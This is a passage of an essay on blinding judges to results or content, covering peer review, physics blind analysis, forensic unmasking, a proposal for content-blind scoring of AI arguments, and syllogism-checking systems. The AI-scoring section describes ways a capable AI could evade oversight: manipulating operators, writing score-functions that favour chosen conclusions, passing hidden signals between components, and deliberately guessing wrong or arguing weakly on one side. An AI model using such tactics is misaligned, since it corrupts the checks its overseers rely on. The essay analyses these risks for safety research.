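The last column shows how many referees noticed an accidental error in the manuscript. Mahoney had written that eight children were divided into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 3 of the 12 referees who saw favourable results pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw unfavourable results and 5 of the 14 who saw none. Referees who saw no results had one clue fewer, because the results listed 12 children. The comparison still suggests that blinding has a drawback, since some of the mistakes that unsympathetic referees find are real and blinded referees may miss them.

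Mahoney suggested that referees could assess a study's relevance and method without seeing its results, but he doubted that this would be enough. The referees' agreement about the method was only 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although they had predicted 0.69. Hiding the results does not reduce this kind of disagreement. Mahoney added that training referees to agree might only teach them the same prejudices.

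A larger experiment in 2008 and 2009 found a similar pattern in medicine. The experimenters sent an invented clinical trial to 238 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals, and 210 returned reviews. In one version the trial found a difference between treatments, and in the other it found none. Reviewers recommended publishing the first version 97.3% of the time and the second 80.0%. They scored the identical methods section 8.24 in the first version and 7.53 in the second, and found an average of 0.41 planted errors in the first and 0.85 in the second. These reviewers had no obvious stake in the question, so they seem to have favoured positive findings as such.

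Economists show a similar preference. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) found that journal editors penalised studies with null results (those that find no clear effect) about as much as PhD students did. The penalty was larger when experts had predicted a large effect. Some of that extra penalty may be reasonable, since an unexpected result can indicate a faulty study. But an unexpected null result from a sound study is also especially informative. Chopra and colleagues concluded that their findings support reviewing studies before the results are known.

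Records of real submissions give weaker evidence. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed submitted manuscripts and found no statistically significant difference in publication rates between those with positive and negative results. After adjustment for the studies' quality and other features, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.96. The data are therefore compatible with no bias, but also with nearly double the odds for positive results.

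### Reviewing a study before its results

Several fields already hide results from the people who choose or assess a method.

| Procedure | What stays hidden | From whom | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results-blind review | Results and their discussion | Editors and referees | They have assessed the question and method |
| Registered Report | Results, which do not exist yet | Everyone | The journal has approved the plan and the researchers have carried it out |
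| Blind analysis | The true result | The researchers analysing the data | They have settled the analysis |
| Sequential unmasking | The suspect's sample and other details of the case | The forensic examiner | The examiner has recorded what the crime-scene evidence shows |

In all four procedures, the judge knows the topic. A referee who has not seen the results of a back surgery trial still knows the trial is about back surgery, and can say whether six weeks is long enough to follow the patients. None of the four tests what happens when the judge doesn't know the topic either.

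In results-blind review, researchers already have their results and may write the introduction and methods to suit them. One of Mahoney's referees, who had received no results, did not see how anyone could write those parts without first having the results. Another said the study would deserve publication only if the rewarded children did worse, and so was judging the unseen result as well as the method.

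Registered Reports deal with both problems. Referees first review the plan before any results exist, so there are none to leak. The journal agrees to publish the study however it turns out, provided the researchers follow the approved plan. Taylor and Yildirim's evaluator can't make this kind of commitment. The commitment also gives researchers less reason to skew their analysis towards an exciting finding. However, a plan can't show every fault the data might reveal, so referees have to look at the study again once the results are in. The format also suits planned experiments better than open-ended exploration or work on data the researchers have already seen.

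### Blind analysis in physics

In *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, Roodman gives an early example of blind analysis from the 1930s, when Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The answer depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector. Dunnington asked his machinist to choose an angle of around 340 degrees, and measured it accurately only when he was ready to publish.

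Physicists make many choices that could reasonably go either way, such as which data to exclude as noise. If they can see how each choice changes the answer, they may drift towards the one they expect. They may also search for errors until the answer looks right and then stop. Roodman describes measurements of how long certain particles last that agreed so closely that chance would produce such agreement only 1.5% of the time. The agreement is suspicious but does not show that any particular measurement was biased.

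One way to prevent such drift is to add a secret number to the answer. KTeV, an experiment on the decay of particles called kaons, had its software report

hidden result = ±(true result) + C,

where the software chose both the constant C and the sign at random. The researchers could still check their work. If two halves of the data gave true results of 5 and 7, and C was 100, the software would report 105 and 107, or 95 and 93 with the sign reversed. The gap is 2 in every case, so a worrying disagreement remains visible while the answer does not. The random sign also kept the researchers from knowing whether a correction had moved the result up or down.

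In searches for rare events, researchers instead hide the part of the data where the event would appear. They decide how to select events and estimate how much background noise to expect, and only then look inside this "box". They usually make the box slightly larger than necessary so they can set its final limits without knowing what is near the edge.

The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory, measured how quickly the spin of a particle called a muon turns in a magnetic field. In one of its several layers of secrecy, the experiment's main clock ran slightly slow, at an undisclosed rate between 39.997 and 39.999 megahertz instead of the nominal 40 (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, 2026). A separate team chose the rate and kept it secret until the analysis was complete (*Run 2/3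 measurement of the muon anomalous magnetic moment*, 2025). The range of possible rates was about 400 times as wide as the uncertainty of the final result, so the researchers could not have used earlier measurements to tell whether they were close to an expected answer.

Five teams then analysed the data, each with its own additional secret offset in the software, so they couldn't compare answers and adjust their methods to agree. They switched to a common offset only after finishing their analyses and passing an independent review. They could then compare results, still without knowing the true value.

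Someone has to keep the offset secret. At J-PARC, an accelerator centre in Japan, researchers measuring an atom-like particle called muonium encrypt it and give it to a person outside the collaboration (*Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC*, 2025).

Hiding a result is harder when many measurements depend on the same data. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps millions of galaxies to study how the universe has expanded. Andrade, Mena-Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Validating the Galaxy and Quasar Catalog-Level Blinding Scheme*, set three requirements for altering DESI's data to hide its results. The alteration must preserve the statistical properties that researchers need for their checks, be hard for analysts to undo, and change the quantities of interest without disturbing others.

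The method kept each galaxy's position in the sky but changed its redshift, the stretching of its light from which astronomers infer its distance, to imitate a universe with a different history. Tests on simulated catalogues and on real data with a second layer of blinding showed that the main analysis choices did not need to change when the true data were restored.

DESI's researchers revealed the results only after they had finalised the analysis, estimated the errors and passed a set list of tests. *DESI 2024 VI* (2024) reports two small changes made afterwards to one part of the analysis. One fixed a software bug and moved the result by less than a tenth of its standard error, and the other had no effect. Researchers using blind analysis can therefore still correct mistakes they find after seeing the results, but Stanford News quotes MacCoun's rule that they should label such work "post-blind"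 and treat it as less credible.

In the break-even formula, a secret offset makes b almost equal to a, because it hides the answer but leaves most checks intact. Even a little bias then makes blinding worthwhile. Arguments in ordinary language have no obvious equivalent to the offset. Adding "not" to a conclusion hides which side the argument was on only if the rest of the argument is changed to match, and the changed premises may then be plainly false.

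### Does blind analysis earn its cost?

The physicist Robert Golub doubts that blinding improves judgment in physics experiments. His paper *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) responds to a 2005 review by Klein and Roodman, which showed that several measured quantities had stayed close to earlier published values before shifting sharply. Golub points out that the large shifts coincided with large improvements in precision, which suggests that better techniques caused them. Klein and Roodman themselves wrote that they could not say conclusively whether bias had affected measurements in the field.

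Golub also argues that blinding makes it harder to find unforeseen errors and notice unexpected events. KTeV had to reveal the hidden sign early so that its researchers could fully assess the sources of error. Golub's other main example is less convincing. A physicist recalled looking for a rare pion decay and concentrating on reducing background noise, because an earlier experiment had indicated that the decay was extremely rare. After another laboratory reported a much stronger signal, the team immediately found it in a place where they could have looked on the first day. Golub treats this as a case of blinding hindering a discovery, but the earlier result had misled the team about where to look, a problem close to the one blind analysis is meant to prevent.

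Some work is hard to blind. Roodman notes that researchers searching for an unknown particle don't know where its signal would appear, so they have no obvious region to hide, even though such searches may be especially vulnerable to bias. They can develop the analysis on a small part of the data and then apply it unchanged to the rest, but if that part is too small, it may not reveal problems. *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics* (2021) criticizes the inconsistent use of blinding in these searches and notes that published articles often don't explain how strict it was.

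In medicine, critics object that blinded researchers might fail to notice that a treatment is harming patients. MacCoun proposes that a separate team monitor the true data for safety while the analysts remain blind. He also wants scientists to test blind analysis as they would any other treatment, measuring its drawbacks and benefits. The physics cases show that large collaborations can finish a demanding analysis while the result is hidden, but not how much more accurate blinding made the results, because nobody knows what the same teams would have reported without it.

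### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

A forensic examiner may have to decide whether a smudged fingerprint or a mixture of several people's DNA matches a suspect. An examiner who has already seen the suspect's sample knows which features would make a match, and may find them in evidence too unclear to show them.

Sequential unmasking controls the order in which a forensic examiner sees information. The examiner first studies the crime-scene evidence alone and records which features are present and how clear they are. A colleague who knows the case then hands over the suspect's sample for comparison. Details that have no bearing on the match, such as a confession, stay hidden until the comparison is finished. MacCoun said in 2015 that forensic laboratories were beginning to adopt simple forms of blind analysis, but he did not say how well these methods worked.

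This procedure avoids much of the loss that Blackwell's theorem implies, because the examiner eventually gets all the relevant information. A judge of arguments could work the same way, first rating the reasoning with the conclusion hidden and then revising the rating after seeing the conclusion. A reviewer could then see how much the conclusion changed the rating, but would still have to work out whether the change came from bias or from a real flaw that the conclusion helped the judge notice.

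The order can also make people reluctant to abandon a first opinion they have written down, even when the later information gives them good reason to. But if examiners may revise their notes freely, the suspect's sample can still influence their reading, so the original record has to remain available. The method also needs a second person to manage the file, which may be difficult in a small laboratory. And it relies on the first stage not revealing the second, which is easier to arrange with a fingerprint than with an argument whose premises point towards its conclusion.

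## How would a scoring procedure for AI arguments be kept from learning the topic?

In sequential unmasking, a colleague who knows the case decides what the forensic examiner sees and when. Tor Økland Barstad has proposed using software to control information in a similar way. An AI writes an argument, other programs assess its individual steps, and another program combines these assessments into a score without receiving any information about the argument's topic. Barstad described the idea in *Alignment with argument-networks and assessment-predictions* (2022) and developed it in later comments and in a draft, *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, which he calls outdated and half-finished.

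The proposal is meant for future superhuman AI systems, which might argue for whatever earns a high score. Barstad did not think it would work well with the systems of the time. He described what a score should take into account but gave no algorithm for calculating it, and nobody appears to have built the system since.

### From a proof to a network of small steps

Barstad's draft starts with a deliberately bad idea and repairs it. In the first version, people ask a superhuman AI for mathematical proofs and mathematicians check them. This gives the AI a direct channel to the mathematicians, which it might use to manipulate them. In the repaired version, other programs predict what the mathematicians would say, so nobody has to read the proofs. Predictions about a whole proof are hard to test, because a mathematician may need months to check one. The AI therefore has to break the proof into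 steps that a person could review in one sitting, preferably in 3 to 30 minutes. Predictions about single steps are easier to test, and together they can cover a proof too long for anyone to read.

Barstad wants to use the same method for other rigorous arguments, such as arguments about whether a piece of code does what its description says or whether an AI design is safe in some respect. The AI writes each argument as a network. Each node holds either an assumption, which a reviewer can accept or reject, or an inference, where the reviewer says whether the conclusion follows. Links show where one node uses another's conclusion as an assumption. The AI also has to explain unclear terms and remove grammatical ambiguity, for instance by marking what each pronoun refers to.

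A strict system could require every node to fit a template. One of Barstad's examples has three lines:

- [X] is to be categorised as [A].
- All entities that are to be categorised as [A] are also to be categorised as [B].
- Therefore, [X] is to be categorised as [B].

Barstad prefers a short list of strict templates, none tied to a particular topic. For example, filling in a template with "Socrates", "human" and "mortal" gives a familiar syllogism. The AI can change those words but not the rest of the wording, which leaves it little room for misleading phrasing.

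Each of Barstad's reviewers considers one node at a time. The judge in an AI debate follows a discussion of the disputed question, but Barstad's reviewers do not need to know the question, and he thinks it is probably better if they don't. A reviewer of an argument's last step says whether the conclusion follows from the listed assumptions, not whether it is true.

### From predicted answers to a score

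The prediction programs estimate how particular reviewers would answer questions about a node. Some questions cover whether the reviewer agrees and how confidently. Others, which Barstad calls meta-questions, cover the node's presentation, such as whether its terms are clear or it fits its template.

The score-function turns these predicted answers into a score. If the programs can predict which reviewers are easily persuaded of contradictory claims, it can give those reviewers less weight. It can also check for warning signs among the others, such as 1% of the hardest-to-fool reviewers rejecting a step when fewer than 0.1% of them would reject a typical step.

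Barstad's post suggests a rough method for scoring the network as a whole. The score-function assigns each node a probability of being wrong and estimates how much the nodes' errors depend on one another. It then runs many simulated rounds, randomly removing nodes in each round according to those probabilities, and counts how often the remaining nodes still support the conclusion.

The bus-line argument can be scored with invented probabilities that each part is right: 98% for P1 (the fall in car counts), 70% for P2 (no other likely cause), 90% for P3 (the general rule) and 99% for the step from these premises to the conclusion. The argument works only if all four are right. If their errors are independent, it survives in 0.98 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.99, or about 61%, of rounds.

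The survey of bus passengers is a separate reason for the conclusion, with a 50% chance of holding up. If its errors are unrelated to those of the main argument, the conclusion keeps some support in 1 − 0.389 × 0.5 = 81% of rounds. If the survey holds up only when the main argument does, it adds nothing and the figure stays at 61%. Both figures measure how reliable the support is, not how likely the conclusion is to be true, since the bus line may have cut traffic even if P2 is false.

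This calculation uses only numbers and links, so the part of the program that does it can run without access to the topic. Estimating whether two nodes would fail together is harder. The survey and the car counts might both be misleading because they come from the same unusual year, and a program would need the text of both nodes to detect this. Barstad mentions heuristics for this, such as checking whether two nodes contain the same step in different words, but he does not say which component would apply them.

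The method also penalises long arguments heavily. A chain of 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to be right, survives in only 37% of rounds. For the chain to survive in 95% of rounds, each step would have to be 99.95% likely to be right.

### How a score-function could favour a conclusion

People could write the score-function themselves, but Barstad thinks they may need help from AI, because an AI that understands how to fool people also understands when they are hard to fool. He compares this to magicians who set rules for other magicians, such as a ban on cards. Some AIs would propose score-functions, and others would test them by trying to write high-scoring arguments for contradictory claims. A score-function would lose points if they succeeded.

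An AI could pass this test by proposing a score-function that separates reliable arguments from misleading ones, but it could also pass by proposing one that gives high scores only to conclusions the AI likes. Barstad's example concerns P = NP, the claim in computer science that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A dishonest score-function could deduct points from any node that reviewers would say concludes that P ≠ NP. High-scoring arguments would then never contradict each other on this question, but only because arguments for P ≠ NP could not get high scores.

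In a later comment, Barstad distinguished two ways to build in such a bias. The score-function could contain a list of favoured conclusions, or it could be intelligent enough to work out which conclusions to favour. His safeguards are meant to keep the score-function from having the information or the room to do either.

### Limits on what the score-function can see

People would write a skeleton of the scoring function, and the AI would fill in the gaps using only permitted operations. The skeleton would give each subroutine (a self-contained part of the program) only the data it needs.

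A subroutine that scores one node does not need the rest of the network, and may not need the node's text either. It might receive only the name of the template and the predicted answers to certain questions. The subroutine that scores the whole network receives the node scores and the links between nodes, but not the nodes' contents.

These limits are useless if the questions themselves reveal the topic, as the question about P ≠ NP does. One remedy is to let the score-function use only questions from an approved list. If the list proves too short, the AI can suggest additions, and the prediction programs estimate what reviewers would say about each suggestion. This makes three levels of question:

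| What the question is about | Barstad's example |
|---|---|
| The argument | Do you agree that 4 is a prime number? |
| The presentation of the argument | Is it clear how to interpret this statement? |
| The question about presentation | Does that question seem aimed at a narrow topic? |

Reviewers could also compare a suggested question with the approved ones and say which seems more likely to favour particular answers. The score-function could use the suggested question only if it seemed no more likely to do so than the approved ones.

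A question can sound general and still favour one side. Suppose the case for the bus line relies on surveys and the case against it relies on traffic counters. A score-function that deducts points for surveys then favours the opponents, although nothing in it mentions buses. Barstad partly addresses this by limiting the number of questions, for example to 40. If all 40 are needed to catch bad arguments across many subjects, using one to influence a single dispute means that some bad arguments in other disputes will be missed.

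Barstad applies the same reasoning to the length of the code. A short program has no room for a long list of favoured conclusions, or for much intelligence. One of his examples is a function that calculates the area of a square. Its author wants it to give the wrong answer, 43, for a square with sides of 10. Testers will only try sides between 3.2 and 4.77, so they would not catch the error. But the exception takes extra code, so a competitor who leaves it out wins with a shorter program. Barstad concedes that this does not always work, and that rewarding short code can sometimes make a program fit the tested cases too closely.

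He also suggests rejecting a score-function if simplifying it would change its verdict on only a few claims, since the code removed may be there just to decide those claims.

The length limit does not cover the separate prediction programs that the score-function calls. These programs would do most of the difficult work, and they have access to the text. If one of them overestimated how many reviewers would accept arguments in favour of bus lines, it would bias the final score, as a biased translator would, however short the score-function was and however little information about the topic it contained.

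### Scoring the abstraction functions

Another safeguard is to pass the network through an abstraction function before the score-function receives it. AIs would compete to write these functions too. Under the draft's proposal, an abstraction function would earn rewards for letting the score-function assess steps efficiently, for making the content hard to guess, and for being simple.

The first two aims conflict, and Barstad does not say how to weigh them. An invented scoring rule, A − wL, shows how much depends on the weighting. A is the percentage of the time that the score-function correctly distinguishes good steps from bad ones, L is the leakage in percentage points, and w is the weight given to secrecy.

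| What the score-function sees | A | L | Score if w = 0.1 | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 80 | 40 | 76 | 40 | −40 |
| Letters for content | 72 | 10 | 71 | 62 | 42 |
| A blank page | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The best abstraction function removes nothing when secrecy has a low weight and everything when it has a high weight. Barstad adds that the abstraction must leave the task feasible, which rules out removing everything, but people would still have to decide how much accuracy is enough.

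Other AIs would measure leakage by trying to guess what the argument supports. Barstad suggests rating a score-function by the share of its code in subroutines whose input does not let any AI guess accurately. But an AI could guess wrong on purpose, which would make the leakage look smaller than it is.

The abstraction function could also pass on a hidden signal. It might list the predicted answers in one order when an argument favours the bus line and in another when it does not. A guesser who did not know the code could miss this, but a score-function written by the same AI could use it. When AIs write and obscure arguments, Barstad recommends using a different system for each task. Using different systems to write the abstraction function and the score-function would likewise make such signals harder to arrange, although the systems might still find a way to cooperate.

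### What each part would see of the bus-line argument

A template for causal arguments could replace P3, the general rule about changes and their causes:

- [Outcome] changed by [amount] in [period], after [event].
- No other likely cause of [outcome] changed in [period].
- Therefore, [event] probably caused the change in [outcome].

This template would fix both flaws in the original argument, which left out "probably" and treated car counts at the bridge as a measure of all car traffic. To conclude anything about traffic as a whole, the AI would have to add the assumption that the bridge counts reflect it, and reviewers might reject that assumption.

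The components would then see different parts of the argument:

| Component | What it sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| AI that writes the argument | The question and the side to argue | Whether anyone will read the text |
| Prediction programs | The text of one node, the definitions it needs, the questions and facts about each reviewer | The rest of the network |
| Node scorer | The template's name and predictions such as "93% agree" and "2% find a term unclear" | The words "bus", "bridge" and "car", and the other nodes |
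| Network scorer | The node scores, the links and estimates of how far errors overlap | The text, templates and predicted answers |
| Human operators | The question and the final score, and perhaps some facts about the nodes | The text, unless they decide to reveal it |

The two scorers are nearly content-blind, but the predicted reviewers are not, because their answers depend on reading about buses and bridges. If a reviewer is lenient towards conclusions they believe, an accurate prediction of their answers includes that leniency. Showing reviewers one node at a time should help with P1, since they may not know which side the node supports, but the node with the final step still contains the conclusion.

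One remedy might be to replace the content with letters when reviewers check a step of inference, and to show them the words only when they check an assumption. Giving less weight to people who accept contradictory claims would not solve this problem, because someone who always favours bus lines may never contradict themselves and so would count as hard to fool.

### Keeping the AI's text away from people

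Hiding the text also limits how much a capable AI can influence the people who operate it. Barstad compares this to chess, where even a perfect player loses to a mediocre one after giving up enough pieces. An AI that can say very little to people may similarly be unable to manipulate them, but nobody knows how little is safe. In the draft, he uses "touching the lava" to describe risky contact with such a system, such as showing people what it has written or running its programs on computers that are not isolated.

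Operators would therefore not see the nodes' text by default. Real people would still have to review some nodes, partly to test the predictions. Barstad suggests that these reviewers work without internet access or close contact with the operators until the most dangerous period is over. They would start with nodes that seem harmless, such as pure mathematics, and as far as possible with human-written arguments.

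Barstad goes much further in one scenario, where operators ask the AI for the source code of a new, trustworthy AI and an argument that the code does what they asked. Without reading either, they run the new AI on isolated computers and compare its answers with those of other AIs. Barstad says people should eventually read both, but only after less risky steps have made the system safer.

If only the score-function is blind, a person can still read a high-scoring argument and notice that it is absurd. Hiding the text from operators too removes this safeguard and leaves them entirely dependent on the score. They also run code that no person has checked, and Barstad himself treats the danger of doing so as unknown.

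### What the system would need first

The draft lists several prerequisites, including an AI of roughly human ability or better and a reliable way to contain it. Of these, the scoring depends most directly on accurate predictions of reviewers and on AIs that try to maximise their score on every request.

The programs may give uncertain predictions, or sometimes none, but their predictions must not be biased or overconfident. Testing the predictions is awkward because the obvious test is to show people the text that the system is supposed to keep from them. If operators test only the nodes that look harmless, they learn little about the rest.

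Barstad suggests a contest he calls a Bayes-game, in which AIs bet on how people will answer. They lose heavily when they are confident and wrong, and can challenge a rival's weak bets. He admits that the AIs might guess which bets nobody will check, and would then have no reason to be accurate on those. To counter this, he again relies on rewarding short code, since treating unchecked cases differently takes extra code. Operators could also use several prediction programs built in different ways and trust them only when they agree.

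The search for contradictory arguments also works only if the AI tries equally hard on both sides. An AI that wanted people to believe the bus line had failed could write a strong argument for that claim and a deliberately weak one against it, which would make the score-function look reliable. In his post, Barstad jokingly leaves this problem as an exercise for the reader. In the draft, he says that AIs that try equally hard on both sides would be trivial to obtain with unlimited training ability, but that he doesn't know how hard it would be in the real world under time pressure.

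### Objections and replies

One commenter pointed out that a score-function could avoid rewarding contradictory conclusions and still reward false ones. Barstad agreed that avoiding contradictions is necessary but not sufficient. The commenter also asked why restrictions written by people would help if those people did not understand what they were doing.

Barstad replied that it is usually harder to make a bowl that leaks only on Sunday afternoons than one that never leaks. Similarly, a score-function that is wrong about only a few chosen claims should be more complicated than one that is right about everything, so the accurate one should win if AIs compete to write simple score-functions.

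The analogy fits deliberate exceptions better than mistakes that nearly everyone makes. A score-function that accepts whatever reviewers accept is simpler than one that also corrects for a common mistake, such as accepting the invalid argument about roses and petals, so rewarding simplicity could favour the worse function. Competing AIs could expose the mistake if it led to contradictions that reviewers would also accept, but otherwise it could survive.

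Another commenter objected that good arguments can support opposite conclusions, and that an AI should be able to argue for a claim and then against it, treating both arguments as drafts. The commenter also did not think human judgement of arguments should count as the ground truth. Barstad replied that experiments and computer-checked proofs also depend on arguments about what their results mean. He distinguished arguments that only sway a reader somewhat from those that firmly demonstrate that a conclusion follows. He said an AI should use the weaker kind sparingly, just as a builder can use some wood in a skyscraper but can hardly build all of it from wood.

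A single new fact could overturn the bus-line argument. A town council might hear reasonable arguments on both sides, and if the score-function allowed neither a high score, the council would get no answer. Barstad accepts that avoiding contradictions may mean covering fewer questions, and that the method may work only in fields with little ambiguity, such as mathematics and computer science. If so, it would be least useful in everyday disputes, where a judge's opinions are most likely to interfere.

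The same commenter suspected that the proposal relied so heavily on the score-function that it only moved the original problem somewhere else. Barstad agreed that it relied heavily on the score-function. But he argued that we can predict when people are reliable and when they aren't, so a score-function can count their judgement only where it is reliable. Without an algorithm, no one can check whether a function simple enough to meet his limits could do this.

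Barstad also concedes that some arguments may not divide into steps that people can follow, because even a small step can depend on many unfamiliar concepts. In those cases, he says, an AI can look for another way to support the same conclusion. For the Pythagorean theorem, it could write a program that proves theorems and then argue that the program works as described. He thinks the method could be useful even if only a small share of arguments fit it. He accepts that nobody should rely on it working out, and suggests exploring it alongside other approaches.

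## How can an argument be stripped of its content and still be checked?

Barstad did not say how an abstraction function would work, but logicians and computer scientists have built procedures that could serve as one. The oldest replaces an argument's terms with letters and compares the pattern with a list of valid forms. Others reduce a dispute to a diagram showing which arguments attack or support which others. A program can check the result without knowing the topic, but someone first has to read the argument to turn it into letters or a diagram.

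### A competition on believable and unbelievable syllogisms

SemEval, a workshop that sets shared tasks for language-processing systems, held a competition in early 2026 for programs that judge syllogisms by their form alone. The competition, Task 11, supplied 960 English syllogisms for training, divided almost evenly among the four groups that Evans and colleagues had used in 1983. One syllogism has the premises that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and concludes that all canines are mammals. The conclusion is believable but does not follow. In the simplest of the four subtasks, 35 teams had to label 191 new syllogisms as valid or invalid.

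The organisers measured bias with a content-effect score, for which Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, give the formula

C = ¼(|VB − VU| + |IB − IU| + |VB − IB| + |VU − IU|).

VB is the percentage of valid, believable arguments that a system labels correctly, and VU is the same for valid, unbelievable ones. IB and IU are the corresponding percentages for invalid arguments. The students in the first 1983 experiment would have scored 65.

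The first two terms compare believable arguments with unbelievable ones of the same validity, which is what "content effect" usually means. The other two compare valid arguments with invalid ones, so they also reflect any general preference for one verdict. A program that labeled every argument invalid would score 50, even though it ignored the content.

The ranking combined bias with accuracy, using the formula accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + C)). A perfect system gets 100.

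### Letters in place of terms

*ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labelled all 191 syllogisms correctly. It works as follows on the 1983 syllogism with the premises "no cigarettes are cheap" and "some addictive things are cheap".

1. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, finds the three categories and names them A, B and C in order of appearance. It rewrites each sentence in one of four forms, which are "All A are B", "No A are B", "Some A are B" and "Some A are not B". The result here is "No A are B. Some C are B. Therefore, some C are not A."
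2. A short program with no language model in it finds the middle term, which appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. Here it is B.
3. The program notes where the middle term stands. B is the predicate of both premises, an arrangement that logicians call the second figure.
4. It notes the forms of the three sentences, starting with the premise that contains the conclusion's predicate. Here they are "no", "some" and "some not".
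5. It looks up this combination in a table. Three sentences with four possible forms each, in four figures, make 256 combinations, of which 24 are valid. "No, some, some not" in the second figure is one of them, so the program answers "valid".

The unbelievable version, which swaps "cigarettes" and "addictive things", produces the same line of letters, so the program can't favour one version the way the students did. The invalid argument about roses and petals becomes "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all C are A", which is not in the table.

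Muhamad and colleagues compared this procedure with asking Gemini to judge the original text. They also report an earlier comparison of several notations.

| | Accuracy | Content-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| **Final test** | | |
| Language model alone | 98.43% | 2.13 |
| Letters and table | 100% | 0 |
| **Comparison of notations** | | |
| Original text | 92.10% | 10.63 |
| Predicate-argument notation | 77.48% | 8.17 |
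| First-order logic | 96.85% | 3.19 |
| Standard syllogism form | 98.95% | 2.13 |

Rewriting statements in predicate-argument notation, which expresses each one as a property or relation applied to something, reduced the bias slightly but also lowered accuracy by almost 15 points.

A notation can also be too unfamiliar for the judge. In *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to judge syllogisms written in different notations. A model trained on ordinary English was 90% accurate and had a content-effect score of 9.57. With the most abstract notation, the score dropped to 5.89, but accuracy also dropped to 59%, not far above guessing.

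### What the perfect scores mean

At least nine teams got a perfect score on this subtask. *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one of their systems, which also used a language model to extract the form and a table to check it. These results show that a good language model can reliably extract the form of short syllogisms, but they give little evidence that hiding the content removed a bias, because the best language models had hardly any bias to remove.

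Kartáč and colleagues calculated the content-effect score expected from an unbiased judge. Random errors rarely fall evenly across the four groups, so the score is almost always above zero. If each group has N arguments and the judge is right about each argument with probability a, the expected score is about 200√(a(1 − a)/(πN)). With 98% accuracy and 48 arguments per group, that is 2.3. Gemini's score of 2.13 is therefore about what chance alone would produce. Only four entries in the subtask scored significantly higher than an unbiased judge would.

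Their own experiment with a weaker model is better evidence. They tested a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on 500 of the training syllogisms. When the model judged the text directly, it was right 84% of the time and had a content-effect score of 14.67, far more than chance would explain. When it only translated the sentences into logical formulas and a theorem-proving program checked the inference, accuracy rose to 96% and the score fell to 2.28. But when the language model judged the finished formulas itself, accuracy dropped to 79% and the score rose to 20.21. The formulas still contained words such as "computer", so we don't know how the model would have done with letters, but the result does show that putting an argument into logical notation is not enough to stop a judge from being biased.

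Some of the labels are also questionable. One syllogism says that no bikes are cars and every bike is a vehicle, so some vehicles are bikes. If bikes exist, the conclusion follows from the second premise alone. The official label is still "invalid", apparently because a proper syllogism may not mention the same category in all three sentences. Gemini called the syllogism valid, which Muhamad and colleagues cite as a case of plausibility misleading the model. Kartáč and colleagues found a similar item about birds and counted it as an ambiguity in the task. They also traced 10 of their system's 21 errors on the training data to labels that were plainly wrong.

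The table relies on an assumption about content. Under the competition's rules, which follow Aristotle on this point, "All A are B" implies that at least one A exists. The argument "All unicorns are horses, and all unicorns have horns, so some things with horns are horses" is therefore valid according to the table. Someone who can read the words knows that there are no unicorns and that the premises give the conclusion no support. A program given only letters has to make the same assumption about every category.

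Placeholders can also help in training. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a language model on syllogisms whose terms were replaced with placeholders, and it reached 96.34% accuracy. A model trained this way still reads the original words when judging an argument, so it has learned to disregard content but is not blind to it.

All of these systems test only the validity of two-premise arguments built from four kinds of sentence. The bus-line argument does not fit because the table has no entry for "probably" or for "a fall that follows a change".

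### Keeping only the attacks

In a real dispute, people usually put forward several arguments that conflict. In 1995, Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to decide which of them stand without looking inside any of them. His method, abstract argumentation, needs only a list of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. Its most cautious version works like this:

1. Accept every argument whose attackers have all been rejected, including any argument that has no attackers.
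2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Repeat until nothing changes, and leave the remaining arguments undecided.

Suppose a town council hears three arguments:

- a: The bus line cut car traffic, because car counts at the bridge fell.
- b: Drivers switched to another bridge, so the counts do not show that.
- c: The other bridge was closed all year, so nobody could have switched to it.

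Here b attacks a, and c attacks b. Nothing attacks c, so the procedure accepts c and rejects b. That leaves a without an attacker, so the procedure accepts a as well. A program can work this out from "b attacks a" and "c attacks b" alone.

The supporters of b might reply with photographs of cars crossing the other bridge, so that b also attacks c. Every argument then has an attacker, and the cautious procedure leaves all three undecided. A bolder version looks for the largest sets of arguments that do not attack each other and that counterattack every outside attacker. It finds two, one containing a and c and the other only b. The program can show that both positions are consistent, but the council still has to find out whether the bridge was open.

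The method also can't filter out bad attacks. If c made an absurd claim about the other bridge, the program would still accept c, reject b and conclude that the bus line had cut traffic. Whoever makes the last unanswered attack wins, so an AI that can produce objections faster than people can answer them would have an advantage. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, note that such frameworks are poorly equipped to judge whether a premise is plausible or how strongly it supports a conclusion. The frameworks also normally take the arguments and attacks as given, so someone has to identify them first.

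Pirozelli and colleagues built a system in which a language model picks out the parts of a text that belong to the argument and identifies the main conclusion. The model then works backwards from the conclusion, looking for whatever supports or attacks each part. Optional steps merge similar parts, add unstated premises and separate attacks on a claim from attacks on an inference. For example, if someone says that it must have rained because the lawn is wet, a critic can attack the claim by denying that the lawn is wet, or attack the inference by pointing out that the sprinkler was on.

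These choices affect what a blind judge would see. Merging two parts removes a node, and adding an unstated premise creates something new to attack. The system also doesn't allow loops, so it could not show b and c attacking each other.

### Passing strengths through a graph

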